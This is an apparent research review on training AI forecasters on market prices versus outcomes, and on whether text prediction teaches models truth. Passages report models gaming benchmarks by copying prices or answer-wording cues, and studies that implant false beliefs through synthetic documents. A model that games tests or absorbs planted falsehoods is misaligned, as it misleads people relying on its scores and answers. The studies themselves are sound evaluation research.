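Developers use market prices as labels because outcomes are noisy ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. An outcome is authoritative, but it arrives late and reveals little about which step of the model's research helped. Prices provide many more labels before the outcome is known, but they can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

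A rough calculation shows how many questions it takes for outcomes to become a better guide than prices. Suppose n questions are about events that each have a true probability of 0.3. The share of events that happen estimates that probability with an average squared error of 0.21/n. If prices on such questions are always off by the same amount b, their squared error is b² regardless of n. Outcomes are therefore the better guide once n exceeds 0.21/b². That threshold is 21 questions if prices are off by ten percentage points, 84 if they are off by five, and 525 if they are off by two. Real training needs more, because the model also has to learn which questions are alike.

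### Training on prices

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis by Amit Levy, directly tests price training. Levy took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket and trained small Qwen 2.5 models to predict the current price. The models could not search for information themselves, but another AI system wrote them a short summary of the news on each question.

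Levy trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question 16 times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's penalty was the cross-entropy between the model's probability and the market's, which is lowest when the two match. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had its penalty fall from 1.66 to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model without this training, scored 0.62 on the same questions.

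The test also used the Polymarket price as the correct answer, so the result shows that a very small model can learn to predict Polymarket prices, not that it forecasts events better than Claude. A forecaster who was more accurate than the traders would have lost points, like the truthful forecaster in the table above.

The larger Qwen models ended up performing about as well as the smallest, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One summary included the false conclusion that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down by the question's deadline. The model's forecast was 100 per cent, while the market's was 0.6 per cent.

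Levy chose prices because training on outcomes had failed. In one set of runs, models trained on resolved questions came to answer 50 per cent to every question. He also tested the effect of noisy outcomes separately, using school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In the other, it depended on how close the model came to the result of a weighted coin toss, which was either 100 or 0, with the right answer used as the percentage chance of 100. After 512 problems, the model got about 75 per cent exactly right when trained on the real answers and about 65 per cent when trained on the tosses. A model rewarded only for correct formatting got 67.5 per cent, so training on the tosses seems to have been no better than training without answers.

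In October 2026, Levy added in a note that a flaw in the training method weakens these outcome-based results. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores within the group, which undoes the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 and the model has answered 0.9 once and 1 once. The answer of 1 has a better Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and a worse one by 0.19 if it doesn't, so 0.9 scores better on average. But with only two answers, dividing by the spread gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse answer −1, whatever the margin. The answer of 1 gets the +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

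This flaw could explain the coin-toss result, since it would push answers away from the exact number and towards 0 or 100. It is a weaker explanation for the models that settled on 50 per cent.

Levy himself has since switched from training on prices to training on outcomes. He trained DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model, on resolved questions and gave it search tools restricted to material from before each forecast date. On 100 questions from a 2026 tournament, it overtook leading commercial models. He found that price training had improved forecasts quickly on heavily traded questions but carried over poorly to others. He thinks this is because people write a lot about heavily traded questions, so a model learns to find a good forecast online instead of working one out. If he is right, the price-trained models had learned to look up what people believed, which was a sensible way to predict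 prices. The evidence is suggestive at best, because he changed the model, the tools and the questions along with the training target.

### Training on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already trained a 14-billion-parameter model successfully on the outcomes of 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. When they used standard GRPO without safeguards, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent. That share fell to 7.9 per cent when they stopped dividing by the spread of the rewards. They showed the model each question once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have let it memorise the results.

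Their best system was trained on about 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated, and answered each question with the average of seven forecasts. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, its Brier score was 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Training on outcomes therefore made a small model more accurate than a much larger one, but it was still much less accurate than the market.

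Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions, after other AI agents had researched each one. On a scale where answering 50 per cent every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models. Without the prepared research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the gain was 3 points instead of 7.

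Mantic's trained model also made different forecasts from the other leading models. It received 40 per cent of the weight in the best combination of five forecasts, alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. A model that learns from events may well have less of the error that other models learn from the same human text. But Mantic did not report how different the forecasts of its base model, gpt-oss-120b, were before training, so the difference may predate the training.

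The choice of scoring rule also affects the noise. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains on outcomes with a logarithmic score and limits forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. A wrong forecast at either limit receives a penalty of 6.9, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score, perhaps for this reason.

Averaging results from past games is a way to reduce the noise without asking a crowd. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate an American football team's chance of winning during a game. Using each game's result as the reward failed because a single result was too noisy and the training corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced it with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position, and kept the training signal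 away from the reasoning. The model's probabilities then matched actual results as well as the betting market's did.

That reward is an average of facts and includes no one's opinion, but it requires many comparable cases. Football teams are often four points behind with ten minutes left, while a question about a particular ceasefire has few precedents. Using prices as labels is most tempting for questions with few precedents.

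A developer can also use both the outcome and the price. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* blended the outcome with a later price, as described earlier. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists several alternatives, such as rewarding the model for the outcome with a penalty for straying from the price, or keeping the outcome as the only target and giving the model the price as an input. Using the price as an input seems better in principle, because a belief can be excellent evidence even when it isn't the target. In the earnings example, a forecaster who sees both the company's forecast of 120 and the analysts' average of 110 can work out that true earnings are 100, a step that isn't needed to predict the average.

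### What AI forecasts add to market prices

If a market's price already reflected all the information in a model's forecast, the gap between the two would not help predict the outcome. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIA Forecaster*, using a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research a question separately, another agent resolves their disagreements, and a final correction makes the forecast less cautious. The test covered 322 actively traded markets, mostly on politics, economics and technology, at five dates each.

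The system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the price's 0.111. Alur and colleagues then looked for the weighted average of the two that best predicted the outcomes. It gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47) and the price a weight of 0.67. So when the system's forecast was ten percentage points above the price, the best weighted average was about three points above the price.

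The combination scored 0.106 on questions held out from the calculation. Its improvement of 0.005 over the price implies a typical correction of about seven percentage points (the square root of 0.005), which is an estimate of the predictable error in the price. A model that matched these prices perfectly would have copied an error that a less accurate system could partly predict.

On 76 questions from another benchmark, Alur and colleagues found the reverse. Their system beat the price, scoring 0.075 to the price's 0.097. Adding the price to the system didn't help, so they conclude that the price had nothing to add. However, a version with the price already in its prompt also scored 0.075, while a version without it scored 0.085. The price probably added nothing because the system had already used it.

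They also scored their system on markets that were still open, treating the market price as the correct answer. Its average squared distance from the price was 0.091 without web search and 0.052 with it, and they take the smaller distance as a sign of better forecasting. That is reasonable if the system knows less than the market, but a system that knew more would score worse on this measure than one that copied the price.

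Copying is a concern in ForecastBench, the benchmark that supplied the 76 questions. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than 70.93.

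ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price, and copying it would have scored even higher.

Dominus also reports that, of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which none of the forecasters had been shown, so even one who exactly copied an earlier price would have scored worse than the market. The two strongest entries were a system from Cassi AI and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each did significantly better than the market when tested on its own, without the correction.

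Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared forecasts against a baseline that copied the market price. On 200 market questions, the price scored 81.5 on the same scale and his agent scored 2.3 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other three AI systems he compared was significantly better than the price either. With so few questions, the comparison could have detected only a large advantage.

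Lee and colleagues kept prices out of the prompt and asked when models forecast better than the market. They gave ten models 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi and collected forecasts at five points between each market's opening and its close. The table shows how much lower (+) or higher (−) the Brier scores of three models with web search were than the market's.

| Model | Just after opening | Halfway | Just before close | Price between 40 and 60 per cent |
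|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17% | −14% | −83% | +30% |
| GPT-5.2 | +9% | −34% | −96% | +22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −8% | −37% | −73% | +5% |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, and none did just before it closed. Seven beat it when the price was near 50 per cent, but all ten did worse than the market when the price was close to 0 or 100. Percentage comparisons exaggerate how badly the models do late on, because the market's error is then so small that a modest shortfall becomes a large percentage. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and the last column includes only 129 forecasts from the 150 markets.

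Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where their model bet one share on every test question. The model made a profit of 52 dollars on stakes of 433 dollars, even though its Brier score was worse than the market's. This was possible because a forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still be right about the direction of some of the market's errors. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 per cent, and the model's bets did no better than chance where the market was confident.

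Market prices seem to be a poor substitute for the truth mainly when the market is new or undecided. Levy chose heavily traded questions, which probably kept the bias in his labels small, but those are also the questions for which a model can most easily find someone else's forecast.

Language models have much less information when they cannot see what others have written. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of Polymarket questions. On recent questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while always forecasting the overall share of events that happened would have scored 0.216.

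### AI and professional forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

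*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, on 20 August 2026. AI systems held five of the top ten places at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Institute's own benchmark, but the human forecasts in it date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this compares improving AI models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

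These contests score forecasts against events, so parity in them means equal accuracy about facts, but it doesn't show how much of the skill comes from reading other people's opinions. Dominus describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. The newspaper concluded that AI lacked the judgment to spot where a market is wrong. A system that copied the market's odds would have scored the same. Only questions that the market gets predictably wrong could distinguish such a system from one that had worked out the answer for itself.

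## Does learning to predict text teach a model what is true or what people say?

Text prediction scores a language model on how well it predicts what people wrote, whether or not it was true. But some writers are right more often than others, and a model that can tell them apart will better predict what each of them writes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this improves prediction in a simple case.

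### What a model gains by noticing a falsehood

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is the assumption that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second, even though few writers overall believe in a flat Earth.

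Ravfogel and colleagues reduce this to passages of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. A truthful passage might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random picks from a long list, as in "capital of France, Korean, Churchill's nationality, Oslo". The model has to predict the last token from the first three.

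Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the model has memorised all the correct answers. If it ignores the first attribute, its best forecast is to give "British" a probability of 0.8 and spread the other 0.2 over the rest of the list. It does better by comparing the first attribute with the memorised answer. After "Paris", the passage is almost certainly truthful, so the model should give "British" a probability close to 1. After "Korean", the last token could be anything, so the model should spread all its probability over the list.

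Cross-entropy charges log₂(1/q) bits for a token to which the model gave probability q. In the 80 per cent of passages that are truthful, the comparison saves log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. In the other 20 per cent it saves log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, because the model spreads five times as much probability over the list. The average saving is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. For a very long list, the general formula is the binary entropy of ρ:

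H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving peaks at 1 bit when ρ = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, because checking rarely reveals anything useful when almost every passage is truthful.

There would be no saving if the attributes were right or wrong independently of each other, because "Korean" would then give no information about what comes next. Once the model detects that the first statement is false, it gives the truth about Churchill a lower probability than before, rather than correcting the passage. Keeping track of what is true is useful to the model only because it helps the model imitate unreliable text more accurately.

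### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false events cluster within articles, using articles in which *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels events as certain to have happened, possible, or certain not to have happened. They kept the 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, of which 2.1 per cent were "certain-false". If those labels fell at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 0.090 per cent, about twice as high.

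This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the annotators judged each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" therefore means that the article says an event did not happen. An accurate article about a cancelled concert would contain several such events, while a hoax article about a concert that never took place might contain none. The count shows that negated events cluster, but not that false statements do.

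The clustering is also slight. By these figures, one certain-false event raises the chance that another event in the same article is certain-false from about 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. By a rough calculation, knowing the first event's label reduces a model's uncertainty about the second by 0.0003 bits out of 0.15. The total may be larger, because a model can combine evidence from a whole document. The hypothesis is still plausible, since some websites publish almost only conspiracy theories, but this corpus can't show how strongly falsehoods cluster.

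### Memory first, then comparison

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on their four-token passages. With 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99, training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorised the correct answers and predicted them with near certainty, even in passages that began with a falsehood. Its internal activity began to separate true passages from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, it stopped predicting the correct answer after a false statement.

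The order of the phases is not surprising, because a model cannot notice that "Korean" is wrong until it has learned "Paris". The second phase began later when false passages were rarer. It still appeared when one passage in a thousand was false, but not when all of them were true.

The simplest version of the network, with a single layer, shows how the comparison can work. The network adds a vector for the attribute it recalls to a vector of opposite sign for the attribute in the text. The sum is short if the two attributes match, because the vectors largely cancel, and longer if they differ. A standard step called layer normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the answer the network recalls for the second subject. The network's prediction is therefore less confident after a false statement than after a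 true one, even though nothing in the network defines truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained small transformers on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false. They also tested Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text, by having it complete a sentence about which language someone speaks after reading two other sentences of the same kind. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely when those two sentences were false than when they were true.

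That is what the hypothesis predicts, although the model could also have inferred from two examples that this particular list contains wrong languages, without having a general concept of unreliable writers. Another result is harder to explain that way. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones, the correct answer became more likely again. The model apparently still had the correct answer available but gave it a lower probability because the examples before it were wrong.

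Ravfogel and colleagues say explicitly that "true" here means "most frequent in the training data", so their network learns to detect departures from the consensus. If most passages gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would memorise Sydney, and a passage that said Canberra would look false.

### Personas

A model might still learn the true answer to a question where the consensus is wrong if it can recognise the writers who are right about other questions. In 2024 Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed that language models learn to represent different personas in their training text, some truthful and some not. A persona could have a recognisable style, such as formal encyclopedia prose or a casual social media tone. The four-token passages contain no such clues, so Ravfogel's model has to rely on the facts themselves.

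Suppose careful writers produce 30 per cent of the text about Australia's capital, and all of them say Canberra. Of the remaining text, 80 per cent says Sydney, so Sydney is the answer in 56 per cent of the text overall. A model that recognises careful writers by their other statements would still learn the truth from this minority, and would predict Canberra with near certainty whenever one of them was writing. But given the question with no sign of who is answering, it would predict Sydney. And if the careful writers also said Sydney, nothing in the text would link Canberra with reliable writers.

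Experiments on conflicting text suggest that models do use such clues. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned faster from formal texts with few spelling errors, and favoured the claims in those texts when sources disagreed. The preference was stronger in larger models. The researchers could create new preferences, or erase old ones, by changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the majority of the data. Models therefore seem to favour a style because texts in that style usually agree with the majority. This is still a reliance on consensus, but across many questions, which is a better guide to the truth than the consensus on any one of them.

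### Scattered errors and systematic ones

The false passages in Ravfogel's experiment contain random errors, whereas people often share the same mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with shared ones. Its training text consisted of 5,000 mathematical problems, each given once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

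Krestnikov then measured how the trained model divided its probability between right and wrong:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + total P of every wrong solution the error generator could produce].

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent under either condition. The table shows results for four model sizes, with an older, pairwise measure in the last column.

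| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Pairwise wins, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

In the largest of these models, the correct solution had 59.0 per cent of the probability when the errors were random, but no advantage when the errors followed one rule. The correct solution's figures under the false rule are slightly below 50 per cent, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings get more probability. With lengths matched, these figures range from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

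Small models put some of their probability on solutions they have never seen, which lowers the right answer's share. Their low shares for random errors therefore do not mean that they favoured wrong answers. In a related test where the training text contained no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the right answer only 64.1 per cent of the probability, while the 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7 per cent. In a second corpus, with fewer possible errors per problem, the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters upwards and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

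An earlier version of the paper relied on the pairwise measure, which compares the right solution with one wrong solution at a time and counts how often the right one is more probable. Each problem had an average of 12 possible random errors. A model that had learned that half of all solutions contain an error, but not which error goes with which problem, would assign 50 per cent probability to the right solution and about 4 per cent to each wrong one. The right solution would then win every comparison, even though it was no more probable than all the wrong ones combined. At 86 million parameters, the right solution scored 37.4 points above chance on the pairwise measure and 9.0 points above chance on the share.

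Krestnikov has also withdrawn two experiments as evidence for an explanation based on compression. Lowering cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a shorter code for the training text. One correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors, so training seemed likely to favour the truth.

The first of these experiments replaced the single false rule with several and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47.0 to 79.1 per cent, but the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The second experiment kept a single rule and lengthened it with a table of up to 64 constants to add to the answer. As the table grew, the right solution's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when measured against the one wrong solution in the training text, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent when measured against everything the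 rule could have produced. In both experiments the models spread the same amount of probability over more wrong answers. Krestnikov now presents compression as the motivation for the work, not as a finding.

The table of constants also produced an exception. With only one constant in the table, the rule adds the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem and leaves the rest of the working correct. This error is systematic, yet the right solution still scored 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the correct steps in the same solutions count against the false one, which would not happen if a rule had corrupted the whole method.

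### Why a model can answer better than its sources

Under a proper scoring rule, a model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions scores best by giving right solutions a share of exactly 50 per cent. The extra nine points at 86 million parameters are a small departure from that optimum and raise the model's loss by only about 0.02 bits per problem. They probably arise because a correct method carries over from one problem to the next, whereas random errors have to be memorised one by one.

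A model's most probable answer can be right even if the model does not favour true answers. Suppose 20 per cent of the solutions to a problem are correct, and the other 80 per cent are spread evenly over 12 errors. Each error then accounts for less than 7 per cent of the solutions, so the correct answer is the most common. A model that reproduced these frequencies perfectly and always gave its most probable answer would always get this problem right.

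The vote-splitting that spoiled the pairwise measure is therefore useful when someone just wants an answer. At 86 million parameters, models that chose the most likely next token at each step solved 52.8 per cent of test problems if they were trained with random errors, and 35.5 per cent if they were trained with a false rule.

Adding more errors makes the contrast sharper. With four random errors for every correct solution, the right solution kept 36.1 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent that frequency alone would give it. With a false rule, the majority wins. When wrong solutions made up 60 per cent of the text, the model favoured the wrong one in 72 per cent of comparisons, and when they made up 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent. (The pairwise measure is fair here, because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.)

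Krestnikov's tests on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, helped to show that errors are harder to filter out when a model can learn to predict them. On problems the models had not seen in training, the right solution's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent when errors were random and about 50 per cent when they followed a single false rule. The share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent when a single digit visible in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn which mistake to expect. When the choice of error followed a fixed formula that the models failed to learn, the share was between 53.2 and 56.1 per cent, much as it was for random errors.

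So it matters whether the model can predict the error, but it makes little difference whether a rule lies behind it. Even with the one-digit rule, the right solution was still more probable than the wrong one the rule selected, with 65.1 per cent of their combined probability at 474 million parameters. These measurements also can't rule out that the share was low because the models had learned the arithmetic less well.

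Krestnikov found one similar result in ordinary prose by changing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. After every "France" was replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of comparisons. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

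### Popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are the everyday equivalent of the false rule. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, has 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (nothing in particular, though many people would say arthritis). *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) recalls that large models of the time, such as GPT-3, did worse than smaller ones because they had become better at modelling the errors in their training text. Similarly, a forecaster scored against the consensus can lose points for knowing more.

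By January 2025 the trend had largely reversed, and the most generally capable models often scored highest. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human baseline on the latest version, where the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer.

However, a model can earn some of the points on TruthfulQA without knowing what is true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-answer version, but Namjoo and colleagues found that the wording of its answers still often reveals which one is correct. Their classifier used six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and its number of negations and hedges, and told correct answers from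 incorrect ones 68.9 per cent of the time without the questions.

Negations were by far the most useful clue, because the correct answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing questions, which left 476 of the 790 questions in the two-answer version. Their classifier shows that a model could score well by favouring answers that sound like corrections, but it doesn't show that leading models do this.

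We can't tell from the scores alone why models got better at these questions. One likely reason is that developers now train models further after text prediction, using ratings from people who mark down claims they know are myths. Another is that encyclopedias and fact-checkers contradict the well-known myths in TruthfulQA, so a model that has learned to recognise careful writers can learn the right answer from those writers even if most people believe the wrong one. Some training text may also contain the benchmark's questions and answers, which have been public since 2021.

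All of these explanations require someone to have spotted the misconception first. TruthfulQA can include only errors that its creators recognized, so a high score doesn't show whether a model avoids mistakes that careful writers still share.

### Claims labelled as false

Correcting a myth usually involves repeating it, which is a problem if the model learns the claim and not the correction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how models absorb false claims. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents that all treated the same falsehood as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents, for example, gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, which is usually 350°F.

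The researchers tested whether the model had merely memorised a sentence by giving it tasks in which the temperature mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Its answers generally fitted the false claim, even when the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. The falsehoods usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones.

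Models adopted false claims less consistently when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square), a model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had presumably been trained on thousands of calculations and explanations that use the real law, whereas few texts depend on the baking temperature of a cake.

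The documents' agreement with one another mattered much more than who appeared to have written them. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody, and found no consistent difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that models favour formal texts, but those texts were competing with others that contradicted them, so a model could use style to choose between them. The documents about cakes all agreed with one another.

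Slocum and colleagues also found that disclaimers saying a claim was false barely reduced the model's belief in it, provided the claim was plausible. Researchers have since named this pattern negation neglect, in which a model trained on text that labels a claim as false comes to treat the claim as true.

This probably happens because training adds up the penalty over every token. The documents averaged about 500 tokens. If one sentence warns that the temperature is wrong and the rest describes crusts and rising times at 450°F, believing the claim helps the model predict nearly every token. The model could predict the documents just as well by learning to expect the claim only in documents with a warning, but nothing pushes it towards that solution unless other documents give the correct temperature.

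Slocum and colleagues also put a tag at the start of each document to stop their models from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The models then mentioned the claim less often but believed it about as strongly as before. They had apparently learned when to talk about 450°F cakes without learning to confine the belief to the tagged documents. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found that this kind of training can also weaken the distinction between other truths and falsehoods, at least in the two small Llama models it examined.

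These experiments train a model on one-sided text after its main training has finished. The main training text includes many documents that contradict a well-known myth, as well as documents that repeat it with a warning label. Negation neglect may therefore be weaker during main training, and may be most harmful for obscure claims that people seldom mention except to deny them.

Across these experiments, the proportion of wrong statements matters less than whether the errors agree. With four scattered errors for every correct solution, models still gave the correct one more probability than its frequency would justify, while a single false rule prevailed with only a 60 per cent majority. Text prediction can filter out scattered errors, but it mostly keeps shared and systematic ones, unless they conflict with much else that the model has learned, as the inverse cube law does. Collecting more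 text helps only if the additional writers do not make the same mistake. For example, if a hundred websites copy a wrong date from one reference book, a model trained to predict those websites will learn the wrong date.

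## What changes when someone manipulates the data, or when the prediction changes the outcome?

The websites that copied a wrong date did so by accident, but people can also plant errors on purpose. A manipulator might change what a model is trained to predict, such as a market price, or the evidence the model receives. Even without a manipulator, a forecast sometimes changes the event it predicts.

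### Moving the target

Suppose a tenth of a crowd are manipulators who give a number 5 units higher than everyone else does, which raises the crowd's average by 0.5. If a forecaster's target is that average, ignoring the manipulators raises her expected squared error by 0.5², or 0.25, so she should predict their effect and include it in her forecast. If her target is the outcome, and she relies on the average of an otherwise unbiased crowd, subtracting the 0.5 they added lowers her expected squared error by the same 0.25.

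Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied transaction records from Intrade, an exchange where people bet on the 2012 US presidential election, and found a "sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation" by one well-funded trader. According to HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade*, this trader accounted for about a third of the trading in Mitt Romney contracts in the last two weeks. Even on election day, the price for Barack Obama, who won, was noticeably lower on Intrade than on the rival exchange Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi still rated the market's forecasts as highly accurate, but a model trained to match Intrade's prices would have learned to underrate Obama's chances.

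Only Intrade knows who the trader was, so others can only infer the motive from the pattern of trades. The same problem arises with the 2024 election. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) reports that Donald Trump's price on Polymarket peaked at nearly 67 per cent, after a rise that coincided with large bets by one person using many accounts. How far this was manipulation is disputed. A rich trader who expects a candidate to win moves the price the same way as one who wants the candidate to look like a winner.

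Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided the question of motive by manipulating prices themselves. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users bet for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets, which was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

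Earlier researchers had mostly expected other traders to undo a manipulation quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute its persistence to traders treating the price as evidence of what others know, so that a manipulated price changes some of their minds. Consistent with this, prices reverted by 47 per cent within a week in markets where Metaculus offered a separate estimate, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance. Markets with more traders also recovered faster. The average market had only 27 traders when the experimenters intervened, so the results probably overstate how long a manipulation of this size would last in a presidential election market.

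*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market with one very large trader and also found temporary distortions. How large these distortions were and how long they lasted depended on that trader's budget, how stubbornly the other traders held their views, and how much they followed one another.

Pushing prices at random, as Rasooly and Rozzi did, would make training labels noisier without biasing them overall. But manipulating prices to favor one candidate moves every related price in the same direction, and a model trained on those prices will learn the bias.

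### Moving the evidence

Manipulated evidence also affects estimates of earnings and predictions of the analysts' average differently. Suppose, in the earlier earnings example with equally precise signals, the company secretly inflates its forecast by 10. The analysts take the figure at face value, so their average estimate rises by 5. If the outside forecaster notices the inflation, she should remove it when she estimates earnings, but allow for its effect on the analysts when she predicts their average.

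If she doesn't notice, her estimate of earnings is 5 too high, which adds 25 to her expected squared error. Her forecast of the analysts' average is only 2.5 too high, which adds 6.25. A forecaster who predicts other people's beliefs therefore loses less accuracy when a deception fools both her and them, so she has less reason to learn to detect it.

Bettors face the same risk with opinion polls. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) describes a stunt involving fake polls before the US midterm elections. The stunt added to concern that someone would try to rig the markets, though it may not have been an attempt to do so itself.

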